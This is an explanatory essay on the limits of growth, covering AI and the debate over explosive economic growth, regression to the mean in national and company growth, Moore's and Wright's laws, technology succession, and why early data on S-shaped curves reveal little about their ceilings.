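However large A becomes, output can't exceed twice B, so output growth falls gradually towards 1% a year. If prices follow costs, the fast task's share of spending also falls, from half at the start to 7% after ten years and 0.6% after twenty. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up a larger share. Aghion, Jones and Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

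Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over that time, American economic growth stayed at about 2% a year.

The strength of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the two-task example, σ is 0.5. At any value below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If these tasks previously made up a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

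(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work that AI could do at a third of the economy. Making all of that work free would raise output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, raise it by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

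Economies have nevertheless grown for two centuries because people keep removing bottlenecks. In one version of Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and output grows exponentially. Jones and Tonetti find the same process in American data. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth from then until 2023 would not have happened. The estimate is rough, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over.

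Growth slows when people can no longer remove the remaining bottlenecks. Suppose machines take over tasks that make up 95% of costs but can never do the other 5%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, making the automated tasks free raises output about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

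### Will AI bring double-digit economic growth?

Bottlenecks are central to the dispute over how much AI will speed up economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10–15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They suggest first deciding how much richer a country could be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6% a year, a rate that would make the country a hundred times as rich in 30 years.

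Moll and Imas accept that standard economic theory allows explosive growth. In a simple textbook model, machines replace workers, the economy can build more machines as it grows, and labour stops being a bottleneck. They argue that five conditions would all have to hold in practice:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on things that need human contact, scarce materials or messy work that machines can't do.
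- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The third condition is about demand, which forecasts often neglect. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle points out that almost all economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, and few examine what people would want the extra output for.

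The case for much faster growth begins with long-run history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in the leading economies has been steady for about 150 years, but world growth sped up greatly over the past 10,000. For most of that time, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and so more output. This feedback loop broke when richer societies began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because a growing economy can build more AI systems much faster than it can raise more workers. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu notes that many countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. However, those countries could copy existing technology, whereas the leading economies would have to develop it.

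Potlogea and Ho use the GATE model to argue that bottlenecks are weaker than sceptics think. In their simulations, world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. When they add obstacles such as workers being unable to change jobs, growth is still 12% once AI can do 40%. GATE leaves out general advances in technology, so explosive growth in this model doesn't require Moll and Imas's fifth condition. But the default version predicts 23% growth for 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Potlogea and Ho conclude that confident predictions in either direction are unjustified.

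The two sides often agree about the mechanism but not its speed. Jones and Tonetti assume strong bottlenecks, with σ at 0.3. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, their model gives growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes hyperbolic. Income in the model then reaches infinity before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

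Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume somewhat weaker bottlenecks, with σ at 0.5. In their most extreme scenario, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the American economy is growing by 15% a year. They give no probability for this scenario. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, largely because it expects automation to arrive sooner than Jones assumes.

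Some participants have bet on the outcome. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and the investor Andrew Ho. At those odds, MacAskill's side gains on average only if the chance of such a rise is above 20%.

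Moll and Imas have the stronger case for the next decade. Growth of 10% or more across a whole advanced economy would require rapid change in construction, care and transport as well as office work, and those sectors also need machines, buildings and permits. The computing example supports them too, but it comes from a period when people still did most of the work, so it is weaker evidence about an economy in which machines can do nearly everything. Moll and Imas make no claim about growth in 2080 or 2100, when the remaining bottlenecks could be much smaller.

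### Delay and overshoot

Each of these limits can have a worse effect if growth responds to it late. Suppose a quantity keeps growing by a fraction g each year for d years after passing its ceiling, because nobody has noticed or because projects are already under way. It then ends up at

(1 + g)^d

times the ceiling. At 3% a year, a delay of 20 years takes it 81% above the ceiling. At 50% a year, two years are enough to take it to more than twice the ceiling. Fast growth therefore makes delays much more dangerous, particularly for things that take years to build, such as power stations and data centres.

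The effect of overshooting a limit depends on whether the overshoot lowers the limit. An industry that has built too many factories can close some of them or wait for demand to catch up. A population that destroys its food supply may fall far below the number the land could once support. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. According to the biologist David Klein, there were about 6,000 by 1963, and they had stripped much of the lichen they ate in winter. After a severe winter, only 42 were left in 1966.

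*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues, used a computer model of the whole world that linked population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. The model included several delays, such as the years before pollution does its harm and the decades for which a young population keeps growing after families become smaller. In the standard run, population and industrial output grow past sustainable levels and then fall during the twenty-first century, as extracting scarcer resources takes up more and more of industry's capital. When the team doubled the initial resources, growth lasted longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

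Economists, including William Nordhaus, objected that the model had no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises long before it runs out, so people learn of the scarcity early and can profit from finding a substitute, which shortens the delay. This objection is strong for traded resources such as copper but much weaker for pollution that nobody has to pay for.

In Do the Math's *Why Not Space?*, Murphy praises how closely the model anticipated world population and carbon dioxide levels thirty years ahead. Graham Turner found in 2008 that data for 1970–2000 matched the standard run well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that newer data best fitted two scenarios that had barely diverged by then: one with larger resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which has a milder decline. Most of the data in all three comparisons come from the years before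 the model's curves turn down, so the close match supports its account of growth but hardly tests its prediction of collapse.

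## How long do high growth rates last, and what keeps some of them going?

A quantity that grows faster than another overtakes it only if the difference in growth rates lasts. In national economies and companies, unusually fast growth tends to fall back towards the average within about a decade, often long before it reaches any physical limit. A few trends have lasted much longer, including growth in the number of transistors on a chip and in income per head in the United States. They depended on a supply of new technologies and on research efforts that grew year after year.

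### Countries

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth in GDP per head from one decade to the next in up to 142 countries. The correlation between consecutive decades since 1950 ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. A correlation of 1 would mean that a country's growth in one decade exactly predicted its growth in the next, and 0 would mean that it was no help. With two decades in between, the correlation was 0.15 in one comparison and about zero in another.

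Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean: after an extreme measurement, the next one tends to lie closer to the average. If m is the average growth rate and g is a country's recent rate, the best guess for the next decade is

expected growth = m + b · (g − m)

where b is the share of the gap that persists. Pritchett and Summers put b at about 0.3. If the world average is 2%, a country that has been growing by 7% a year should therefore expect about 3.5%.

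Regression to the mean differs from damping. Growth on a logistic curve slows as the quantity approaches its limit. An extreme growth rate usually falls because it was partly the result of temporary luck, such as a high price for a country's main export. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, 2016) illustrates the difference with companies' returns on capital. Companies with the highest returns in 2005 had lower returns by 2015, and those with the highest returns in 2015 had also had lower returns in 2005. Competition could explain the first pattern but not the second, because it can't reduce returns in earlier years.

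Pritchett and Summers also examined 28 episodes in which income per head grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, almost exactly the world average. Their method couldn't detect episodes shorter than eight years, so it may have missed many. Seven episodes were still under way when the data ended, but leaving them out doesn't change the median. Only Taiwan, South Korea and China stayed above 6% for more than 20 years.

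Fast growth can end suddenly. Brazil's income per head grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980, then hardly grew for 22 years. Pritchett and Summers found that the risk of such a slowdown depended far more on how fast a country was growing than on its income, although some economists blame a "middle-income trap" that slows countries as they become moderately rich. At China's 2011 income, a country with average growth had an estimated 4.5% chance of a sharp slowdown, compared with 14.4% for one growing as fast as China. For a country with average growth and an income of $20,000 per head, the chance was only slightly higher, at 5.7%.

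They used these regularities to forecast growth in China and India from each country's past growth and income alone. Official statistics for the following decade now allow a rough check of those forecasts.

| | Growth per head, 2000–2010 | Forecast for 2013–2023 | Actual growth, 2013–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9.7% | 5.0% | About 5.6% |
| India | 6.0% | 4.2% | About 4.8% |

Both countries grew somewhat faster than forecast, but their growth was much closer to the forecast than to their earlier rates. Two countries are a small test. Many economists also suspect that China's official figures are too high, and if so, its actual growth was even closer to the forecast. Compounded to 2033, China's old growth rate would have given it an economy of $60 trillion, against about $21 trillion in the regression forecast.

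Income per head in the United States, by contrast, has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, which multiplies it nearly twentyfold. Denmark's growth was just as regular. Pritchett and Summers used its growth rate from before the First World War to project its income in 2010, and the result was within about 1% of the actual figure. These cases are consistent with regression to the mean, because 2% is the mean, so extrapolation and regression give the same forecast.

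The examples also involve some selection, because today's leading economies are the ones that kept growing. In 1890 Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany, and a forecaster at the time would have had little reason to leave it off a list of leading economies.

### Companies

Fast growth fades in companies too, but it lasts longer in sales than in profits. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok studied American listed companies from 1951 to 1998. They counted how many grew faster than the median every year for several years in a row. If each year were an independent coin toss, half would beat the median for one year, a quarter for two years in a row, and so on.

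| Years in a row above the median | Expected by chance | Sales | Operating profit | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Twice as many companies had five good years of sales growth as would be expected by chance, but long runs of profit growth were only about as common as chance would produce. A company can keep sales rising by cutting prices or opening more shops, whereas high profits attract competitors. The sales figures slightly overstate how long growth lasts, because only companies that survive ten years can have a ten-year run, and on average fewer than half of the sample did.

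Investors often pay for growth that few companies achieve. Chan and colleagues considered a share priced at 100 times yearly earnings and assumed this multiple would fall to 20 over ten years. For the investor to earn 10% a year, earnings would have to grow by 29% a year over the same period. Only about one company in twenty grew that fast.

A company's size matters as well. Mauboussin collected the inflation-adjusted sales growth of the world's 1,000 most valuable listed companies from 1950 to 2015. The table shows how many grew by more than 45% a year over different periods.

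| Sales at the start | One year | Five years | Ten years | Median growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 15.1% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 9.8% a year |
| $1.25–2 billion | 5.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5.1% a year |
| $4.5–7 billion | 3.8% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% a year |
| Over $50 billion | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% a year |

Statisticians call such frequencies base rates, and a forecaster can start from them before considering what is special about a company. In early 2015 Elon Musk hoped that Tesla's sales would grow by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion. No company in the matching group had done that. Tesla's sales grew by 32% a year, to about $95 billion in 2025. That was faster than nearly every company in the group, but it left Tesla with little more than a quarter of the sales that Musk's target implied.

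Base rates can also mislead. In 2017 an analyst expected Amazon's sales to grow by 16% a year, from $136 billion in 2016 to $517 billion in 2025. In earlier work, Mauboussin and Callahan had found that no company with sales above $100 billion had ever grown that fast for that long, as they note in *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (2021). Amazon had nearly reached the target by 2022.

Mauboussin and Callahan suggest that software and other intangible assets have changed the odds of growing quickly, because a company can copy them cheaply once it has paid to develop them. Median sales growth over five years was 7.9% a year for technology companies, compared with 5.0% for manufacturers. Technology companies' growth rates also varied more, and their declines were more severe. BlackBerry's sales, for example, shrank by 27% a year for a decade.

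The most extreme recent forecasts come from the AI industry. In 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, projected that its sales would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or by 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, checked almost 18,900 five-year periods since 1950 in which American companies started from a similar size, and found none with growth that fast. OpenAI expected sales of about $13 billion in 2025, and reaching its target of $200 billion in 2030 would then take growth of 73% a year. That is also unprecedented, as is the 75% a year that the software company Oracle forecast for its cloud business.

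The 18,900 periods overlap and come from only 2,229 companies, so they are weaker evidence than 18,900 independent periods would be. By a common rule of thumb, if something has never happened in n independent cases, its probability could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 2,229 companies, that is 0.13%. This figure applies to a company picked at random. OpenAI's chances must be better, because its sales were growing by about 250% in 2025. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026) accepts that past results don't make OpenAI's forecast unachievable. It adds that most of the fastest growers on record grew that fast by buying other companies, which makes growth at this pace from a company's own products look even rarer.

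### Energy technologies

Energy technologies can grow exponentially for longer than most companies. In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell described in *Nature* how such technologies typically grow. According to Shell's *growing pains* (2009), a blog post about their article, a successful energy technology grows by about 26% a year for around 30 years. This thousandfold rise takes it from the first pilot plants to about 1% of the world's energy supply. Growth then becomes roughly linear until the technology reaches its final market share.

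The lifetime of power plants helps to explain why their growth shifts from exponential to linear. Suppose the world will eventually need 3,000 plants of a new type and each lasts 30 years. Factories that build 100 a year would reach that total in 30 years, and could then continue at the same rate indefinitely by replacing old plants. Factories that build 300 a year would finish in ten years, after which most of them would stand idle until the first plants wore out. Manufacturers therefore have reason to stop expanding at around 100 a year. Production then stays constant, and the number of plants grows in a straight line.

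Wind power has followed this pattern quite closely. Since 2020, world generation from wind has risen by roughly 200 terawatt-hours a year, with no clear acceleration. Solar hasn't followed it so far. It passed 1% of world energy between about 2019 and 2023, depending on how electricity is compared with fuels, yet generation grew by 29% in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. Solar has also outgrown many earlier forecasts. Its growth may still turn linear, but at a higher level than Kramer and Haigh's rule implied.

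In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), Aleh Cherp and colleagues fitted sigmoids to data from individual countries and picked out those where growth seemed to have stopped accelerating. In the median country, onshore wind at its fastest added 0.8% of the total electricity supply each year, and solar added 0.6%. Half of the scenarios that limit global warming to 1.5°C require wind to add more than 1.3% a year worldwide and solar more than 1.4%. Countries that started later moved through the early stages faster, but their peak growth was no higher.

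In 2024, the world's solar generation rose by an amount equal to about 1.5% of all electricity, more than twice the peak that Cherp and colleagues had found for the median country. The average for countries that adopted solar panels early, when they were expensive, was a poor guide to worldwide growth once panels were cheap. Cherp and colleagues' result has held up better for wind, where costs fell less and large projects still need sites, permits and grid connections.

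### Moore's law

The best-known example of long-lasting exponential growth is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years. About six of them came from making chips larger, since the H100 has nearly 70 times the area of the 4004. The other 19 came from packing transistors more densely.

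For the first three decades, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink all the dimensions of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor k. It can then switch k times as often. The power it uses is proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the switching frequency. C falls by a factor of k and V² by k², while f rises by k, so each transistor uses k² times less power. Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the chip gives off no more heat than before. With k at about 1.4, each new generation doubled the number of transistors and raised the clock speed by 40% for free. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

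Dennard scaling, which let engineers shrink transistors and run them faster without increasing the heat per square millimetre, ended in the mid-2000s, when they could no longer lower the operating voltage much. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers reduce the voltage at which the transistor switches on. If the operating voltage stays fixed, another round of shrinking with faster switching doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Even at an unchanged clock speed, the heat rises by 40%.

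Designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* describes clock speeds as flat since 2004. Intel's desktop processors had gone from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. Two decades later, the fastest ran at about 6 gigahertz. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have passed 5,000 gigahertz.

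Whether Moore's law still holds depends on the measure. The number of transistors per chip kept growing throughout, but Constantin cites industry estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose back to where it was around 2005. If those estimates are right, Moore's law in its original sense, which included cost, ended more than a decade ago. Growth in speed also depends on the measure, since over 20 years peak arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold while the rate at which memory chips can deliver data rose only 30-fold.

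Constantin expects transistors to stop shrinking by about 2030, for two independent reasons. A transistor only a few nanometres long takes so little energy to switch that random heat motion can flip it, and the light that prints the circuits can't resolve much finer details. Stacking transistors in layers could still raise the number per chip at least tenfold, although the layers are harder to cool. So a limit on one component needn't immediately stop the whole chip from improving, just as chips kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising.

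Keeping up the pace took more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues divided chip companies' research spending by skilled workers' wages to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. By 2014, doubling chip density in two years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers had therefore grown by almost 7% a year, while chip density grew at a constant rate. At that rate, if the workforce grows by 1% a year, the share of workers doing this research has to double about every 12 years.

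The steady growth of American incomes has a similar explanation. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the country's total research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity growth didn't speed up. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep income per head growing at the same pace.

Doubling a processor's transistor count added 2,300 transistors in 1971, whereas doubling the H100's would add 80 billion, so a researcher today adds many more transistors than one in 1971 did. But a constant growth rate requires ever larger additions, and in both cases people managed these only by putting in exponentially more research. The supply of researchers may therefore also limit growth, unless machines take over much of the work.

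### When one technology replaces another

A trend can last longer than the growth of any single technology behind it. In a hypothetical example, each technology in a series follows a logistic curve with r = 1 a year. Each has a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one's and reaches half its ceiling eight years after the previous one reached half of its own. Users always choose the best technology available.

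| Year | Second technology (ceiling 100) | Third technology (ceiling 1,000) | Fourth technology (ceiling 10,000) | Best available | Best available if there is no fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 50 | 50 |
| 16 | 98 | 18 | 0.06 | 98 | 98 |
| 20 | 100 | 500 | 3.4 | 500 | 500 |
| 24 | 100 | 982 | 180 | 982 | 982 |
| 28 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,820 | 9,820 | 1,000 |

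The best available performance rises tenfold every eight years, or about 33% a year. On a logarithmic scale, it climbs in gentle steps around a straight line, which forecasters call the envelope of the individual curves. Growth stays exponential only as long as successors keep arriving on time with high enough ceilings. If the fourth technology never comes, performance levels off at 1,000.

The best available performance doesn't show this in advance, since the last two columns are identical up to year 24. Predicting whether the trend will continue requires looking at the candidates for the next technology, which are easy to dismiss. In year 20 the fourth technology performs less than 1% as well as the third, but eight years later it performs five times as well.

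The speed record for aircraft doubled about every 11 years from 1906 to 1976, then stopped rising because no successor to the jet engine arrived. Alberto Santos-Dumont set an official record of 41 kilometres per hour in 1906. Propeller planes had raised it to 755 by 1939, when they were close to their limit, because propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Jet engines then took over, and an American SR-71 spy plane reached 3,530 kilometres per hour in 1976.

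The SR-71's 1976 speed record still stands. If the earlier trend had continued, the record in 2026 would be about 85,000 kilometres per hour, roughly twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Rockets can go much faster than the SR-71, but they didn't become the next generation of aircraft. At higher speeds, the air heats a plane's skin so much that ordinary materials fail, and fuel use climbs. Demand also faded because satellites took over much of the spying and most airline passengers preferred cheap tickets to fast flights. Airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

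The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil built a general theory on the succession of technologies. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how much computing power $1,000 could buy from 1900 onward. The trend continued through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and the growth rate rose slightly over time. Kurzweil concluded that when one technology reaches its limit, the pressure to replace it leads people to develop the next. He expected three-dimensional chips to follow flat ones.

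Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with logistic curves, objects that a chain of small sigmoids usually forms a larger sigmoid, with later technologies bringing smaller gains or taking longer to arrive. For example, the table could be changed so that the first successor raises the ceiling tenfold and each later one multiplies it by the square root of the previous factor (3.2, then 1.8, then 1.3). The total increase then stays below a hundredfold, however many successors follow.

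Modis is right that growth along the envelope must eventually slow, and the airspeed record shows that pressure to find a successor doesn't guarantee one. But his objection gives no way to predict when growth will slow. Anyone who had used it in the age of vacuum tubes to predict an imminent slowdown in computing would have been wrong for at least 70 years. Kurzweil's claim is well supported for computing but weak as a general law, because he started from a technology that had already had several successors.

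### Wright's law

Falling costs can also keep growth going. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built so far doubled. Many other products have since shown the same pattern, though with different percentages. If N is the total number ever produced, the cost of a unit is

C = C₁ · N^(−w)

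where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and w measures how quickly costs fall. A 20% fall per doubling corresponds to w = 0.32.

The formula doesn't mention time. But if total production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that N = N₀ · e^(gt), then

C = C₀ · e^(−wgt)

and the cost falls exponentially too. If total production doubles every two years, for example, the cost falls by 20% every two years, or by nearly 11% a year. An observer who plots cost against the calendar sees something like Moore's law, although in Wright's account the cause is production rather than the passing of time.

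Cost then stops falling exponentially when production stops growing. Suppose a factory has made 100 units in total and keeps making ten a year. The next 20% cut in cost takes ten years, the one after that takes 20, and the third takes 40.

Lower costs raise sales, which add to total production and lower costs further. Whether this loop can sustain exponential growth by itself depends on how buyers respond. If a price cut of 1% raises yearly sales by ε%, and prices follow costs, then

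dN/dt ∝ N^(wε)

Growth is exponential only if wε equals 1. With w at 0.32, a 1% price cut would have to raise sales by 3.1%. If buyers respond less strongly, the growth rate declines over time. If they respond more strongly, growth is hyperbolic for as long as the stronger response lasts. Few products attract so many new buyers for decades, so sustained exponential growth in production usually also needs something else, such as subsidies, rising incomes or new uses for the product.

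Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues tested Wright's law in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies. For each year, they fitted six formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did nearly as well. This was because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, and the two laws make the same prediction when that happens.

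The sample probably makes progress look more regular than it is, because people rarely collect decades of data on products that failed. The test also can't show how much of the fall in costs was due to production. A government that subsidises a new technology to make it cheaper relies on Wright's law. If costs fall with time regardless of production, it could save money by waiting.

The Second World War offers a better test, because the American government ordered huge numbers of aircraft, ships and weapons for reasons unrelated to their falling cost. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied these orders in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) and attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway. If that split holds for other technologies, a slowdown in production would slow the fall in costs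 but wouldn't stop it.

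## Can early data show where a curve will bend?

Early data usually can't show where a curve will bend. Measurements from the early part of a sigmoid give a good estimate of the growth rate, but they contain little information about the ceiling or the date of the inflection point. Damping has barely begun at that stage, so curves with very different ceilings still look alike. Sandberg and colleagues explain the reasons in detail and illustrate them with simulations. Forecasters can do better when they have information about the ceiling from a source other than the curve.

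### How faint the early signal is

On a logistic curve, the growth rate is r(1 − x/L). When a quantity reaches 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by 1%, say from 0.7 to 0.693. If the ceiling were twice as high, the rate would have fallen only to 0.6965. To tell the two ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to detect a difference of half a percent in the growth rate, and most real data are far too noisy for that.

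Early data could show where a logistic curve will bend if the measurements were perfect. The curve has three unknowns (the starting level, the growth rate and the ceiling), so three exact measurements determine it. The logistic curve in the earlier tables starts at 1, with r = 0.7 and a ceiling of 1,000. Its exact values in years 0, 2 and 4 give the correct ceiling of 1,000. If the last measurement is 1% too low, the calculated ceiling drops to about 480. If it is 1% too high, the calculation gives no ceiling, because the three points then imply that the growth rate is rising. With measurements from years 6, 8 and 10, by which time the curve has passed half its ceiling, the same errors shift the answer by only about 3%.

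Statisticians call a parameter structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if real data can. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) proves that the final size of an epidemic is structurally identifiable in a generalised logistic model. But early data may give only a lower bound on a curve's final size. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2023) fitted a logistic model to 22 simulated measurements from the first five days of a tumour's growth. The fit showed that the tumour's maximum size was larger than any size observed, but gave no upper limit.

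The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because many combinations of ceiling and inflection date fit equally well. If the ceiling is twice as high and the inflection point comes one doubling time later, the early part of the curve is practically the same. Collecting more early data doesn't help much. A reader commenting on a blog post by the mathematician John Cook used 10,000 simulated measurements from the start of a logistic curve and could estimate the growth rate to within about 10%, but the estimates of the ceiling and the inflection point were still poor.

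When growth is fast, this trade-off makes the date of the inflection point less uncertain than the ceiling. A tenfold error in the ceiling moves the inflection point by 3.3 doubling times, which is 3.3 years if the quantity doubles every year but 66 years if it doubles every 20 years.

### When even perfect data are not enough

The calculation with three exact measurements works only if the curve really is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe sigmoids more generally with the equation

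y′ = k · H(y) · y

where y is the size of the quantity, y′ is its rate of increase and k is its growth rate before any damping. H is the damping function. It equals 1 when y is close to zero, falls as y grows and reaches zero at the ceiling. For the logistic curve, H is the familiar bracket, 1 − y/L, but other processes can have a very different H.

One of their examples is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

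where "min" means the smaller of the two values. Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H stays at 1 and growth is purely exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls in a straight line to zero. The table shows three such curves, which all start at 1 with k = 0.7 a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 500 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 7 | 134 | 134 | 134 |
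| 9 | 413 | 543 | 545 |
| 11 | 494 | 951 | 2,208 |
| 13 | 500 | 997 | 4,639 |

The three curves are exactly equal until year 7, so no number of perfect measurements taken before then could distinguish them. The inflection point comes at half the ceiling, just as damping begins, so the growth rate does not fall before the yearly increase starts to shrink.

This example is artificial, but Sandberg and colleagues consider such functions crude approximations to many real cases. Early and late growth often depend on different people. The first buyers of a new technology may be enthusiasts who behave quite differently from the majority, so their purchases may reveal little about how many others will eventually buy it.

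Two simulated epidemics show how this can happen without an artificial formula. Sandberg and colleagues divided a population into a small group with 10% of the people and a large group with the other 90%. In the first epidemic, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group were immune, and infected people in both groups became infectious after one day. In the second, 10% of the small group and nobody in the large group was immune, but people in the large group took ten days to become infectious. Cumulative case numbers matched until about day 18, so a health ministry with only those numbers would have had to make the same forecast for both epidemics up to that point. The numbers then diverged sharply. At most 25% of the population could catch the disease in the first epidemic, compared with 99% in the second.

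Even data up to the inflection point may not be enough to predict where a curve will level off. Sandberg and colleagues also plotted four curves that are identical up to their shared inflection point at 0.5. After that, damping increases at different speeds, and the curves level off at 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. A forecaster who assumed a logistic curve would predict a ceiling of 1 for all four, which is 50% too high for the lowest.

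### How the information shifts from rate to ceiling

Early measurements of a logistic curve can't reveal its ceiling, because a different ceiling would leave them almost the same. In an earlier table, doubling the ceiling changed mainly the late values, while doubling the growth rate greatly changed the early ones.

Measurements are therefore informative about the growth rate until around the inflection point, and about the ceiling after that. Sandberg and colleagues cite 2018 work by Aidan Daly and colleagues that found the same switch with a more general method. In the logistic example in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle parts of the curve left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings, while data from only the middle and late parts weren't enough to determine the growth rate and the starting level.

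Timing matters even when an experimenter can change the ceiling. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) studied a model of growing cells in which the experimenter raises the ceiling for a limited time. Raising it early revealed less than raising it later, because the ceiling has little influence on early growth. For a forecaster who can only watch, another decade of old data from the exponential phase therefore adds little, but a few accurate measurements near the bend can add a great deal.

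### What happens when people fit the curve

In one experiment, Sandberg and colleagues used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. They took five measurements, at times −5 to −1, when the curve had reached at most 27% of its ceiling. They added a random error to each measurement, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which was larger than the true value at the first three points. They then estimated the ceiling with a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of possible ceilings and gives more weight to those that explain the data well. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate.

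These averages make the task look easier than it was. The method started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so a forecaster who ignored the data would have estimated exactly 1, the right answer. Knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias, but the estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14. The typical error, which combines bias and variation, was about the same, at 0.19 with the growth rate known and 0.18 without it. Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

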